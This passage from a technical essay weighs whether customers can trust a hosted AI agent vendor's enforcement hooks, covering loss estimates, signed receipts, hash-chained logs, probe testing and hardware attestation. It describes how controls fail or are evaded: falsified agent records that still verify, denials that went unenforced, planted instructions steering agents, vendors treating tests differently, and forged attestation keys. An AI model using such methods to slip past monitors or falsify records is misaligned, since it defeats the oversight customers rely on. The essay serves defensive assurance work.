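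Every vendor is exposed to at least some of these failures, and most customers can reasonably live with that. The case against relying on a hook has to be made for a particular action, and it needs four premises:

1. The action could cause a loss that the customer cannot absorb or reverse.
2. Only the vendor's code stands between the agent and that action.
3. The customer's threat model includes that code not working as promised.
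4. The customer would not learn of the failure in time to prevent the loss.

If all four premises are true and the remaining probability is too high to accept, the customer should not rely on the hook for that action. Whether the probability is too high is a judgement about risk that does not follow from the premises.

Whether the customer could survive a loss matters more than whether the loss can technically be reversed. Errico distinguishes effects that can be undone, such as a deletion with a recovery period, from those that cannot, such as a sent email or a financial transfer, and adds a category for effects that set off others in connected systems. But an email inviting colleagues to lunch is irreversible and harmless, while a company might be able to restore a deleted database in a week and go out of business in the meantime. On Microsoft's account of the Copilot fault, most companies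 would survive it, though one whose legal duties forbid the processing itself might not.

The customer has most control over whether the vendor's code is the only barrier. If the agent's database account is read-only, a failed hook cannot lead to a deletion. If the bank requires an employee to approve each large payment in the bank's own system, the vendor cannot complete one alone. The model's tendency to refuse harmful actions does not count as a barrier, for the same reasons that hooks are needed.

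Bugs alone are reason enough not to trust the vendor's code, and some are almost certain over the life of a product, so distrusting the code does not mean accusing the vendor. The risk of less common failures depends on who the customer is. Storm-0558 could have opened nearly any mailbox on Exchange Online, but it chose those of officials who dealt with China. A foreign ministry should therefore include a state-backed intrusion at the vendor in its threat model, while a chain of bakeries can probably leave it out and concentrate on bugs.

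How soon the customer must learn of a failure depends on the action. With email, the customer would have to know before the message is sent, so a later alarm cannot help with the first one. Detection is more useful where harm builds up over time or the customer has a few hours to recall a payment. Even then, the documented cases are not encouraging. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. A Microsoft 365 specialist who writes for Office 365 for IT Pros did not notice the Copilot fault in his own affected environment until a reader mentioned it.

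The same agent can pass this test for some actions and fail it for others, as these examples show. The examples assume that the vendor's code might fail and that the customer would not find out in time.

| Action | Could the loss be unrecoverable? | Is the vendor's code the only barrier? | Is the hook alone unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising routine meeting notes | Very unlikely | Yes | No |
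| Deleting records that the customer can quickly restore from its own backup | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Paying a large invoice that an employee must approve at the bank | Yes | No | No |
| Paying a large invoice with no further approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sending files from a customer database through the vendor's own email tool | Yes, if the data is sensitive enough | Yes | Yes |

A customer who reaches the last two rows can still use the vendor. The customer can let the agent prepare the payment and have someone else send it, or add an approval step at the bank.

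### Data the vendor already has, and security teams the customer lacks

One objection is that a customer who already trusts the vendor with its data has little reason to distrust the vendor's hook. This is partly right. If Microsoft hosts a company's email, enforcing Copilot's rules elsewhere will not stop Microsoft, or someone who breaks into Microsoft, from reading that email. A company that cannot accept this has a problem with its email provider that existed before it deployed an agent.

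But a vendor can do more harm when its agent can act than when it only holds data. A vendor that stores a company's invoices can leak them, and if its agent has the company's payment credentials, it can also empty the company's bank account. The agent may also reach systems at other suppliers whose data the vendor never held. Customers can also reasonably let a vendor store their data but forbid a particular use of it. In the Copilot case, Microsoft already had the emails, and its customers had objected only to Copilot processing them.

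The other objection is that large vendors are better at security than most of their customers. This is often true, and a good reason not to replace a well-run hosted agent with a badly run one in the office. A small company that did so to escape a rare vendor failure could easily expose itself to more common failures of its own. Once Microsoft had logged the Copilot issue, it took three hours to find the fault and start deploying a fix, which would be an excellent time for many IT departments.

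A vendor's size does not guarantee security, however. In 2023 a customer, the State Department, detected the intrusion before Microsoft did, although it needed Microsoft's log to do so. A large vendor is also worth more effort to attack, because one success can expose thousands of customers.

The customer is usually choosing between the vendor's control alone and the vendor's control plus a small one of its own. A customer can set a useful payment limit at its bank without being better than Microsoft at security, as long as the limit keeps working when the vendor's hook does not.

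### An expected-loss example

Suppose a company's agent can pay suppliers, and that a planted instruction or a mistake by the model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of producing one fraudulent payment of $30 million. The vendor's hook stops such a payment 99 times in 100. The chance of the loss is then 1 in 1,000 per year, and the expected loss is $30,000 per year. (These figures are invented.)

If a second control would cost $80,000 a year, comparing that with the expected loss of $30,000 a year would favour relying on the hook. That may be the right choice for a company with billions in the bank. It is probably wrong for one with $10 million, because the payment would end the business. The expected loss doesn't reflect this, since it would be the same for thirty losses of $1,000 every year. Over ten years, the chance of ruin is about 1 percent. Some owners would accept that risk and others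 would not, but they should consider it along with the expected loss.

Limiting the action may be much cheaper than adding a second control. If the bank caps total payouts from the agent's account at $100,000 a year, the expected loss from the same failure falls to $100 a year, and the company survives the worst case.

The calculation also assumes that the fraudulent payment and the hook's failure are unrelated, but an attacker can make them coincide. Suppose the hook's 1 percent failure rate comes from a single outage of about four days each year, and the 1 in 10 is the chance that an attacker is at work. An attacker who tries once on a random day has a 1 percent chance of success, but one who keeps trying all year will succeed during the outage. The chance of the loss then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and the expected loss rises to $3 million. A low failure rate is therefore less reassuring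 against a patient attacker than against accidents.

### Why two controls from one vendor may fail together

A second control helps much less when a single cause can disable both it and the hook. Suppose each fails 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together only 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each control's failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty update to software they both use, that cause alone disables both 1 time in 200, and coincidence adds very little to that. The results for the payment example, without the patient attacker, are as follows.

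| Controls | Chance that all fail when needed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hook alone | 1 in 100 | $30,000 |
| Hook and an independent control | 1 in 10,000 | $300 |
| Hook and a control that shares half its failures | About 1 in 199 | About $15,100 |

The independent control cuts the expected loss by 99 percent, and the one with shared failures cuts it by only about half.

Controls from the same vendor often share causes of failure. They may rely on the same login system, update process or administrator accounts, or on the same mistaken assumption among developers. Storm-0558 could use the key it obtained to access mailboxes across organisations because they all depended on one vendor's way of checking tokens. A legal order or a dispute can likewise affect everything the vendor operates.

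In *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, Freestone (2026) notes that the labels, data loss prevention rules and access restrictions customers had during the Copilot fault all belonged to the same platform as the AI. Freestone compares this to a bank whose vault door, alarm and cameras all depend on one circuit breaker.

Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells a separate control layer for AI, and the article overstates the case. Microsoft says the access restrictions kept working, so not everything on the platform failed. The labels and the rule are a better example of protections failing together. The label only marks an email and the rule has to act on the mark, so they work as a single protection, and both failed when Copilot's code picked up the email anyway.

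Buying the second control from another company helps only if it removes the shared cause of failure. A customer might put a rival's product between the agent and the customer's payment system, but let administrators log in to that product through the agent vendor's identity service. Anyone who could forge those logins could then switch off both controls.

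## What logs, receipts and tests can show about the vendor's enforcement

A customer that cannot add an independent control might instead look for evidence that the vendor's hook works. The vendor can supply records of what the agent did, and the customer can compare them with its own logs or test the hook by attempting forbidden actions. Any of these can expose a failure, but showing that there was none is much harder.

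### How a signed receipt works

Suppose the customer's policy service refuses an email that would send the customer list to a stranger. AARM requires a signed receipt for the refusal, just as it does for an email that is sent. Errico specifies what the receipt must contain.

| Part of the receipt | Required contents | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters and time | Send email, outside address, customer list attached |
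| Context | Session identifier and what the session had done so far | The session had read personal data |
| Identity | Person, service account, agent and their privileges | A sales employee and the assistant acting for them |
| Decision | Result, matching rule and reason | Deny, because of the rule on outside email |
| Outcome | Result of execution and any error | Not sent |
| Signature | A signature that others can check offline | Computed over everything above |

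If someone had to approve the action, or the system postponed it, the receipt must also record how that ended.

To sign a receipt, software writes the contents in a fixed format and computes a signature from them with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature without contacting the vendor. If somebody later changes "deny" to "allow" in the receipt, the check fails.

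Signatures protect individual receipts, and linking the receipts in a hash chain also protects their order. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) uses roughly the formula hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the i-th record, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is the hash function. If someone deletes the second of three records, the third record's hash no longer matches the one recomputed from the remaining records.

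Deleting the last record of a hash-chained log leaves the rest of the chain valid, because no later record depends on it. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes, only someone who holds a later record or a statement of the chain's latest hash can detect a removal. A vendor that holds the signing key could also rebuild the whole chain. The customer can guard against both by regularly saving the latest hash on its own systems.

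AARM requires signatures on receipts but only recommends hash chains, and only for the log of session context, not the receipts. A vendor could therefore meet the requirement with receipts that are individually valid but can't be used to detect that one is missing.

The outcome is the weakest part of a receipt from a hosted agent. The customer's policy service can sign its own decision, but only the vendor can observe what its runtime did next. If the vendor signs a report that an email was not sent, the signature does not show that the report is true, but it makes the report hard to deny later, which could matter in a dispute.

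### Valid records with missing entries

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a hash chain protects a record when the software that writes it is at fault. They added a hash chain to aider, a programming agent, and then made aider falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

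Records can also lose entries without interference. Dai and colleagues ran another programming agent, SWE-agent, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of the 28 runs in one set. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the agent.

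Database crashes can also leave a log incomplete. Shaw tested a policy service that saves each decision to a hash chain before answering. In one configuration, the database confirmed each save before writing it to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the service had already sent out, and every chain still verified because it was only shorter. With the safer setting, Shaw found no such loss in 70 runs with deliberate faults and 155,946 requests. So careful engineering can prevent accidental losses, at least on the one laptop Shaw used. But the customer of a hosted agent can't see which setting the vendor chose. Some designs don't attempt completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records, explicitly excludes it from its goals.

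In tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing records with an outside copy exposed alterations far better than reading the records closely. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each and showed the altered and original versions to language models and people. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. In a separate set of runs, comparing records with the researchers' outside copy caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

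The outside copy came from a test environment that captured everything passing between the agent software and the model. A customer cannot install anything between the two when the vendor runs the agent. The nearest equivalent is a log at the customer's own tools, which records only the calls that reach them.

### A denial that stopped nothing

A log of decisions can be complete and accurate even when none of the denials is enforced. Patchwork is a third-party tool that applies a customer's rules to Claude Code through the hook that runs before each tool call. Patchwork's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a fault that lasted from February 2026, when the developers introduced the hook system, until 16 April. During that time, Patchwork logged every denial correctly, but Claude Code carried out the denied actions anyway.

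Patchwork's reply contained a field called "allow" set to false, but Claude Code expected a field called "permissionDecision" set to "deny". Claude Code ignored the unfamiliar field, treated the reply as neither allowing nor denying the action, and proceeded. The fault disabled rules against reading password files and running destructive commands. It also disabled Patchwork's own fail-closed behaviour, because the denials it sent after internal errors used the same wrong format.

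The developers found the fault in a routine review of the audit trail, which had two entries for the same tool call. The first, at 19:55:42, was marked "denied", and the second, one second later, was marked "completed". The developers had tested the policy engine and its replies, but not whether Claude Code actually stopped.

The vendor's hook was not at fault here, although a stricter one would have rejected an unrecognized reply. Signing the audit trail would not have helped, because the denials in it were genuine. The "completed" entry exposed the fault, and it existed because Claude Code also called Patchwork after each tool finished. A hosted agent's customer gets such an entry only if the vendor sends one or the action reaches a tool that the customer logs.

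### Agents missing from the audit log

Sometimes the vendor has no suitable record to send. In a version of *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* from the end of March 2026, Anthropic warned that Cowork activity was not included in its audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, which customers use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. It told customers that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

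Anthropic closed much of this gap in August, when it announced that Enterprise customers could retrieve transcripts of Claude Cowork sessions, including prompts, responses and tool calls (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). The extension also covered Claude Code on the command line and in the desktop app. It excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

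By November, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* no longer labeled the Cowork records as beta. For the Claude Platform, which developers use to build their own software, the Compliance API still supplied administrative and file events but no prompts or responses.

Cowork can also send events to the customer's monitoring system as they happen, in a standard format called OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events cover every tool call and whether a person approved it, but current versions omit the tool's inputs by default. Sessions that begin on the web or in the mobile app and scheduled tasks in the cloud always omit them. Without the inputs, a customer could learn from the events that Cowork had sent an email but not that it had blind-copied an attacker. The customer would have to look for that in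 the Compliance API's transcript.

An audit log can have gaps that the vendor has not documented, which customers therefore cannot plan for. In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that if a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it, the audit log could omit that Copilot had read the file. Microsoft fixed the fault, but until then, a missing log entry was not evidence that Copilot had not read a file.

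### Matching the vendor's receipts with the customer's logs

The customer can look for such gaps by comparing the vendor's receipts with records that the vendor does not write. The comparison has to run in both directions, because a call in the customer's log with no receipt suggests that the vendor's records are incomplete, while a receipt with no matching call suggests that the action never happened.

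Suppose the customer's database logs 1,000 calls from a hosted agent in one day, and the vendor supplies 997 receipts, each recording a decision to allow a call. Each receipt matches a different logged call in operation, parameters and time, so three calls have no receipt.

If the database log is accurate and the matching is correct, the three calls show that the vendor has not supplied a receipt for every call. They do not prove that the agent bypassed the hook, because the missing receipts have several other possible explanations.

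| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The runtime skipped the hook | The policy service was working but received no request for the call |
| The policy service answered too late and the runtime failed open | The policy service logged the request and a slow reply |
| The vendor lost the receipt | The policy service logged a prompt decision to allow the call |
| The vendor had not yet exported the receipt | The receipt appears in the next day's export |
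| The runtime sent an approved call twice | The database logged two identical calls close together |
| A person or another program used the agent's account | The database recorded a different client or network address |

The policy service's log is especially useful because the customer writes it. The vendor's internal logs might settle the remaining cases, if the contract lets the customer see them.

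The last cause in the table can leave the question permanently open. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which a mail gateway records four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. People may have used the same account, so Zhao classes the fourth email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it. A customer can avoid much of this trouble by giving the hosted agent an account that nobody else uses. It also helps if the vendor puts the same identifier in the receipt and the call.

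A logged call that matches a denial is more serious than one with no receipt, because even one such call is direct evidence that a refusal did not take effect, unless the policy service allowed the same call on a later attempt.

The 997 matches are evidence about those 997 calls only. The database has no record of what the agent did with the vendor's own web search or code-execution tool. Equal totals would not have shown that every call had a receipt, since three missing receipts and three receipts for calls that never ran would also give 1,000 on each side. A recorded approval does not show that the action ran, and receipts for calls that never ran can arise without wrongdoing. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second limit and 287 requests got no answer, although the chain had recorded a decision for every one.

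Zhao proves a more general limit. If no independent record covers an action, a vendor that always consults the hook and one that skipped it once and omitted that action from its records could leave their customers with identical evidence. No analysis of that evidence could tell the customers which vendor they had. One well-documented exception is enough to refute a claim that the vendor enforced every decision, but to support the claim, the customer needs independent records that would have revealed any exception.

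Such records are harder to get when the agent calls a tool that belongs to another supplier. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving a call should sign a receipt for it, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner, and publish it in a public log. The company that runs the agent could not forge these receipts without the service's key. Receipts need little computing time, with one taking about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify on a laptop. The obstacle is that services have little reason to issue them, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The receipts might also be incomplete, since the log's operator could return some valid receipts and withhold others.

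Reconciliation also comes too late to stop an email. A tool that can log a call can often also block it, which would prevent the loss.

### Testing with actions that should always fail

A customer can test whether the hook works without waiting for a real violation. AARM's check for its interception requirement is to set a rule that denies an action, submit the action, and verify that the action does not run and that a denial receipt exists. To test the rule about outside email, the customer could have the agent read made-up personal data and then ask it to send the data to an outside mailbox the customer controls.

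The tester needs to check the mailbox as well as the log, because a log like Patchwork's would show a success. If no email arrives and the policy service received no request, the model probably never tried to send one, so the test doesn't show whether the hook works.

Tests like this find large faults quickly. A hook in shadow mode, which blocks nothing, fails the first test. If an administrator has left Anthropic's hooks inspecting only 95 percent of requests, the chance of passing 300 tests in a row is about 1 in 5 million.

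Rare faults are much harder to exclude. Suppose the hook blocks the forbidden action in all 300 tests. If it fails independently with probability p in each test, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.99 percent. A hook with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such test series, so statisticians call 0.99 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound.

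| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Misses that the bound allows at 10,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true failure rate could be zero. Most misses would be harmless, because the policy service would have allowed most of the calls anyway. If the agent makes 10,000 calls a day and the service should refuse one in 1,000, a 1 percent failure rate lets through a call that should have been refused about every ten days. That may be tolerable for a rule about meeting notes, but not for a $30 million payment that could close the company. 300 clean tests barely exclude the 1 percent failure rate assumed in that earlier example.

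The calculation requires the tests to be independent and to resemble real use. Three hundred tests in one afternoon may amount to little more than one test of that afternoon's software. If the hook fails only during a four-day outage each year, all 300 will probably pass. Tests on 300 different days of the year would almost certainly include the outage. Resemblance to real use matters just as much, because a customer who tested Copilot's confidentiality rule only on inbox messages would have missed the January 2026 fault, which affected Sent Items and Drafts. An attacker who has found an uncovered path will use it every time, however rare it is in ordinary work.

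The bound fails if the vendor's system treats tests differently from real actions. A dishonest vendor could recognise the test mailbox or account and enforce the rules perfectly there. The difference can also be accidental, for instance if the test account receives updates before other accounts. Using ordinary staff accounts and varying the wording, addresses and times makes tests harder to distinguish from real actions, but the customer still can't confirm that the vendor treats the two alike.

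Test results also go out of date. If the vendor changes the runtime every week, keeping a 1 percent bound on each version takes 300 new tests a week, and the customer may not know when a change occurred. The customer needs hardware evidence, rather than more tests of this kind, to check whether the vendor is still running the code that passed.

### Certificates for individual actions

Several proposals from 2026 would attach more evidence to each action, so that an auditor could examine it without relying on one vendor's log format. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes an action certificate, which combines a standard description of the action with runtime records, any human approvals, the material needed to repeat the policy decision, and data for detecting alterations. The certificate also records whether anyone could have stopped the action. For some products, the certificate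 system only receives a report after the action, and Wang labels those cases "observe only".

Wang tested the design on 96 simulated action records, made by running 24 scenarios through four kinds of agent runtime. The system chose the expected response (allow, simulate first, ask for approval or block) every time, compared with 58 percent for fixed rules. It could also replay every decision. But on average, runtime receipts existed for only 51.6 percent of the expected stages.

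The completeness figure matters most to the customer of a hosted agent. Wang attributes it to deliberately including runtimes that offer weak control or only report afterwards. The certificates could not include evidence that those runtimes did not produce. The perfect scores are less informative, because the benchmark comes from the same project as the system and its scenarios are not public. When Wang removed the part that protects certificates against alteration, the system still chose the right response every time, so good decisions are evidently not proof that the records can be trusted.

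In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose receipts signed by both the agent and a separate governance service. Each receipt identifies the exact version of the policy, so an outsider can repeat the decision and check that it followed the rules. They also define an escape rate, the share of forbidden actions that run anyway. This is close to what a customer most wants to know about a hook, but they have not yet published any measurements of it.

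Repeating a decision shows that the policy service applied its rules correctly to the action it received, but does not reveal actions that never reached the service. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) suggests a different use for certificates, which is to require proof that selected actions meet a stated condition before anyone accepts them. If the customer's database required such a proof, it would reject a call that had skipped the check, even if the vendor's hook had never run.

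## Hardware attestation of the code that the vendor runs

Remote attestation can show a customer whether the vendor is still running the software that passed the customer's tests. The vendor's hardware produces signed evidence of which software it has loaded, and the customer checks that evidence before relying on the machine. In principle, a vendor could host an agent and still prove to the customer that the promised enforcement code is in place.

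### From a hash to a released password

The vendor's software has to run in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even an administrator with full control of the operating system cannot read or change what is inside. Cloud companies rent out such environments as confidential virtual machines.

Suppose a vendor runs the sales assistant in one, and the customer wants proof that a hook checks every email before it is sent. The exchange could go as follows.

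1. The vendor publishes the enforcement software. The customer, or a reviewer the customer trusts, inspects it and computes its hash.
2. The vendor loads the software into the isolated environment, and the hardware computes a hash of what it has loaded. This hash is the measurement, and changing one line of code would change it.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report with the measurement, the random number, and the hash of an encryption key whose private half exists only inside the environment.
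4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, checks the random number to rule out an old report, and compares the measurement with the hash from step 1.
5. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the password for its mail system with the key from step 3 and sends it. Only the measured software can decrypt it.

The last step matters most because a vendor that loads altered software never receives the password, so that software cannot send email from the customer's account. Google Cloud sells the components for this kind of arrangement. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a service in which Intel, not Google, can verify the environment before the environment receives any encryption keys.

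Attestation also lets the customer decide whether to accept an update, which AARM's vendor requirements do not cover. Each new version has a new measurement, so the comparison fails until the customer accepts that measurement. But if the vendor releases a version every week, the customer must review each one, pay someone else to review it, or accept the new measurement on the vendor's word. Urgent security fixes would also have to wait for the customer's approval.

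### What has to be inside the measured boundary

A genuine attestation report is evidence only about the software it covers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) sketches an agent with a single attested boundary around its core, memory, credentials and tool-call checks. For the report to be evidence about the enforcement hook, the boundary needs to contain at least the following.

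| Inside the boundary | What could happen if it were outside |
|---|---|
| The agent runtime, including the hook | A second copy of the runtime, without the hook, handles some of the requests |
| The hook's settings | The measured hook runs in shadow mode and blocks nothing |
| The credentials for the tools | Other software uses the mail password directly |
| The only route out to the tools | A tool call leaves over a connection that bypasses the hook |

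Suppose a vendor attests the hook but keeps the customer's mail password in an ordinary database. A maintenance program with access to the database can take the password and send out the customer list without going through the hook. This can happen even if every attestation report is genuine and matches the expected measurement, and the hook blocks every forbidden email that reaches it.

Withholding a password from the vendor does not help if the vendor also runs the tool that the password protects. Microsoft hosts both Copilot and the mailboxes that Copilot reads, so a customer has no mail password to withhold. Attesting Copilot alone would leave the mailboxes open to Microsoft's other systems.

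Settings are easier to cover with attestation. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that some confidential virtual machines put the hash of a policy file in a separate field of the attestation report, so the customer can check the configuration along with the software. A vendor could do the same with a hook's failure setting and rollout percentage.

The language model can run outside the attested boundary because it is not part of the trusted computing base for the customer's rules. The customer's data would then leave the boundary each time the runtime called the model, which is a privacy problem but does not affect enforcement of the rules.

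### When the vendor keeps its code secret

The comparison in step 4 requires a hash that the customer can compute or at least has reason to trust. If the vendor's code is secret, the vendor has to supply the hash. Imamura points out that the customer can then confirm that code with this hash is running, but not what the code does. The customer therefore still has to trust the vendor, though the vendor can no longer change the code unnoticed.

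One solution is to publish only the part that enforces the rules and let the private agent run inside it. Imamura proposes another, which keeps all of the vendor's code secret. This one uses two programs that anyone can inspect, each running in an attested environment. The first compiles the vendor's source code and certifies which program it produced. The second audits the same source code and certifies the results. Both certificates contain the hash of the source code, so the customer can conclude that the running program came from the audited code.

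Imamura has built a proof of concept of the audit step. It runs a security scanner on Python code inside an Intel processor's isolated environment. A vendor could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that customers specify which audits they require. The choice of audit matters because a general security scan can find risky code but would not establish that every tool call passes through the hook.

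### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs the best-documented deployed system of this kind. *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that process AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple publishes the measurements of all the servers' software in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains a list of available servers, checks their attested measurements against the log, and encrypts the request only for servers that match a release. Apple's load balancers forward the request but cannot read it.

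The servers have no remote shell and no general logging, so Apple's staff have no ordinary way to inspect one while it is running. Each server deletes the user's data after responding. Apple also makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and the device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers.

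Researchers can download the software and check whether it works as promised, but not always before users rely on it, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after adding it to the log. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over how servers enter the system.

All of this is strong evidence about who can read the data but no evidence about which actions are allowed. Apple promises to use the data only for the operations the user requests. If planted instructions led the model to propose an email to a stranger, a server running exactly the published software could return that proposal, and every attestation would still be correct. Deleting data after each response also makes some rules harder to enforce. Errico's sample rule on outside email needs the session's history, so the device would have to send that history with each request or apply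 the rule itself.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including tool use by agents. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent suppliers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

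Using several suppliers partly answers an early criticism from Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), which argued that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. On Apple's own servers, the vendor and the chip maker are the same company, so a customer who distrusts Apple gains much less from Apple's signature. Even on Google's servers, devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

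Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute. Google describes a chain of servers in which each checks the next, so the user relies on the first for assurance about the rest. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system for Google, including the lists that restrict what data can leave it, but noted that its coverage of several components was limited.

### Attested guardrails and agent runtimes

A few research groups have applied attestation to the enforcement code. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system for developers who want to prove that a safety filter checked their agent's output (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The developer's private agent runs inside a public program that contains the filter and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. For each response, the hardware signs a report containing the public program's measurement and a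 hash of the user's request and the agent's response, so a developer cannot attach a genuine report to a different response.

The researchers tested this with the open-source agent OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud. They altered the filter's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification detected every change. The filters and the agent ran 25 to 38 percent slower inside the isolated environment than outside it, and producing each report took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as the smallest suitable ordinary one ($0.192 an hour instead of about a cent), but the difference came to roughly $1,600 a year.

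In the same experiment, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content. A developer could have shown a valid proof for every unsafe response the filter missed, because the proof shows only that the filter ran. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. A fixed rule about email addresses would not have this weakness, and the public program could contain a governance hook instead of a filter.

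A more serious problem for a hook is that the private agent is loaded after the measurement. If the agent can run commands inside the environment, it may be able to interfere with the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text prompts, which would rule out many useful agents, including any that run code in the same environment.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a prototype that separates the agents from the enforcement code within one confidential virtual machine. The agents and the model have the lowest privileges and no network access of their own. Every tool call goes through a more privileged component, which checks it against the customer's policy. The policy can restrict the tool, its parameters and the number of calls, or require the user's permission, which the hooks from Microsoft and Anthropic cannot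 do. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping agent reads a planted instruction that guitars must be bought in pairs, and the policy's limit of one purchase blocks the second.

With each result, the customer receives a report that covers the model, the agent, the request and the policy, as well as a log of the agent's actions. The log is better evidence than an ordinary vendor's receipts, because the customer knows which software wrote it. The researchers used a theorem prover to show that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega system produced the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

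On web tasks, each step took 7 percent longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36 percent longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures exclude the time to compute measurements. Attesting the platform, model and agent for the first time took about 25 seconds in total, but later requests can avoid most of that time. Attesting each request and its result took about 0.2 seconds.

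The researchers tested a prototype of Omega that does not yet include the hardware separation between agents and enforcement code. They estimate that the separation would add almost no delay. But it is what would stop a compromised agent from changing the policy check, so the tests are better evidence of Omega's speed than of its security.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is another working prototype, but it protects different people. It puts the agent runtime, the model and other companies' applications in separate attested virtual machines on the user's own device, to protect the suppliers' secrets from the device and from one another. The overhead was below 5.15 percent on a development board that imitates the required Arm hardware, which nobody sells yet. The design does help with Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be small, because it replaces about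 300,000 lines of trusted management code with about 27,000, plus the agent runtime.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes turning the customer's rules into a grammar and having attested software prevent the model from writing any action that the grammar does not allow. Sharma checked the design in a small formal model with 324 distinct states and found no violations, but has not measured on real hardware whether it meets its target delay of under a millisecond. The grammar restricts only the form of an action, so a harmful email in a permitted form would still be sent and recorded as compliant.

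*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do. This is closer to what a customer wants to know than a hash of the code, but it depends on having observed every action.

### Attacks that forge the evidence

Attestation replaces some of the customer's trust in the vendor with trust in the chip maker. A primer on AMD's version, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), lists what the customer still relies on, including AMD, its firmware and the cryptography. An attacker who obtains the key a chip uses to sign its reports can produce a valid report for software that is not running.

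In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack that extracts attestation keys from servers. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the attack, which uses a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With those keys, they could also run AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation for its graphics chips. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

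*Proof of Cloud* (2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000 and notes that both chip makers exclude them from what their products defend against. That exclusion is reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud provider to guard the building and wants protection from hackers, but much less so for a customer who distrusts the vendor, because a vendor with its own data centre can open the machines. An ordinary attestation report does not show where a machine is or who has physical access to it.

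An attacker does not always need physical access to forge attestation reports. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged them using software alone on the first generation of AMD processors with this form of attestation.

Customers can reduce the risk by requiring the vendor to run the agent in someone else's data centre, so that the vendor's staff cannot reach the hardware. Imamura recommends neutral hosting for this reason. *TEE Anchor* (2026) offers a tool that lets an organisation vouch for its own machines, and a customer could reject reports from any others. This helps only if that organisation is not the distrusted vendor. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in its system has a similar purpose.

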